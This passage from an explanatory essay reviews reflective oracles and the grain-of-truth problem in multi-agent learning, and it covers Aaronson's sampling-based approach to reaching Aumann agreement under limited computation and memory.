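No computer can implement an oracle for every machine, but Fallenstein and colleagues show how to build one for a limited set of questions from an ordinary game. Each machine must ask only questions in the set, and there must be a limit on how many times it calls the oracle. With ten questions and at most three calls per machine, the game has 70 players, each with two options. An equilibrium of this game gives ten probabilities, which are the oracle's answers. Finding an equilibrium can take a long time, but storing ten probabilities is easy. This finite case seems the most relevant to agents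 with little memory.

### A grain of truth

Reflective oracles are also relevant to learning. Realizability requires a learner to start by giving the truth a probability above zero. When people learn about each other, each must give the others' actual strategies a probability above zero, a condition that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a *grain of truth* in 1993. This condition is hard to meet when everyone is learning, because each player's best strategy depends on her beliefs about the others' strategies, and the others must consider that best strategy possible.

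*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until betrayed, and then betray forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so it is among the strategies the players consider. But if they also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer among them. In general, a Bayesian agent needs to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about.

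They found a much larger set that avoids this, made up of the strategies a machine with a reflective oracle can carry out. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. They also proved that one such oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that get as close as one likes to the right answers, but nobody can tell how long that will take.

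The program first guesses rough answers to a few questions and checks them by running the machines for a few steps. It then adds a question, makes the guesses more precise and runs the machines for longer. If no refinement passes the check, it goes back and changes an earlier guess. It goes back to each stage only finitely often, so every guess eventually stops changing. By the tenth stage, each of ten answers can take any of 1,025 values, which gives about 10^30 combinations.

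A grain of truth is not enough if the players do not know what game they are in. Suppose one player of matching pennies always repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always chooses heads. The second wins only a third of the time and could do better. But if it began with a strong belief that choosing tails would end all future reward, it never tries tails and so never learns this. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. The chance that each agent is playing almost as well as possible against the others then approaches 1.

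*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) repaired a gap in this work. Leike and Taylor, who co-wrote both papers, now judge that the earlier one did not quite correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new paper covers known games as well as unknown ones, and includes an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy. Everything in it is limit-computable, which is still beyond any program that must finish by a deadline.

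*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious version so far. Its agents predict their own actions together with what they will observe, so each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. An agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, such an agent can cooperate because it expects the copy to choose as it does, whereas Fallenstein's players would defect.

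Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind can have a grain of truth even if they consider every computable universe. They combine a reflective oracle with a prior that favours universes with short descriptions, which no program can compute exactly. They suggest in the abstract that these idealised agents might set a "gold standard" for learning among many agents. The oracle removes the contradiction in predicting oneself, but as an answer to the storage objection, this approach has the same weakness as the rest of its family, because it assumes far more computing power than any finite brain has.

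### Sampling states instead of listing them

Aaronson's 2004 paper instead starts with agents that can do only a limited amount of calculation. Aumann's theorem assumes that agents keep probabilities for every state and revise them after every remark.

The conversation can be short. Aaronson asks only that the two agents' estimates end up within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If they take turns announcing their current estimates, 1/(δε²) messages are enough, however much each of them knows. With ε and δ both at 1/4, that is 64 messages. The bound holds because, as long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability above δ, each message raises the average square of an estimate by more than δε², and this average can't exceed 1.

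The agents can work out what to announce by sampling. Suppose the bookkeeper wants to know what share of her possible states lead to a wrong total. She can pick states at random, according to their probabilities, and count how many give a wrong total. By a standard bound that Aaronson also uses, 185 samples put her within ten percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time, whether there are 1,024 states or 2^400. She never has to list the states, and she can forget each one after checking it. But sampling is unreliable for rare cases. With 185 samples, she has an 83% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one state out of a thousand.

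Before a conversation, the bookkeeper has to sample states that her colleague's memory might be in, given what she knows. For each of these, she samples states that *he* would then think *her* memory might be in, and so on, with one level for each message. With ten samples at each branch and three messages, she draws 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 states. When he announces an estimate, she gives more weight to the samples that would have made this announcement likely. She can therefore reason about states of her own brain, as he might imagine them, without going through them all.

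If a tiny difference in an estimate could change the message, an approximate estimate might produce a different conversation than an exact one would. Aaronson therefore has the agents add a little random noise to their messages, so that small errors hardly affect the chance of any given message. He proves that even an observer with unlimited computing power, who knows the true state and reads the whole conversation, could barely do better than chance at telling these agents from perfect Bayesians.

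The time this takes does not depend on how much the agents know, apart from the time needed to draw and evaluate each sample. But it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), so halving ε multiplies the exponent by at least 64. Even with ε and δ both at 1/2, a very loose standard of agreement, Aaronson's bound is more than 2^36,864 samples and evaluations. If states are 10,000 bits long, it would be quicker to go through all 2^10,000 of them. He calls the procedure impractical but expects that others can improve it. One reason it takes so long is that his agents cannot sample directly from the states that fit what they have already heard, whereas people probably can to some extent.

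Sampling also leaves part of the storage objection unanswered. The bookkeeper no longer needs a probability for every state, but she has to hold several complete states at once to follow a branch. She needs either spare capacity or a way to sample only the relevant facts. Aaronson also assumes that she can draw samples from her colleague's point of view. He defends this by saying that the state of the world includes both their minds, which is the assumption that led to the objection.

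Wei Dai doubted that people could reach agreement by trading estimates in this way. In *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, he points out that each person must know exactly what the other could have observed, and must know that the other knows this, and that a single mistake invalidates the whole chain of reasoning. According to a comment below the essay, even a version of Aaronson's procedure that computer scientists considered practical would probably be beyond people, most of whom can't multiply three-digit numbers in their heads. Dai thought it would be much easier for people to tell each other what they know, as the colleague who replied "0%" could have done by saying "you dropped a digit".
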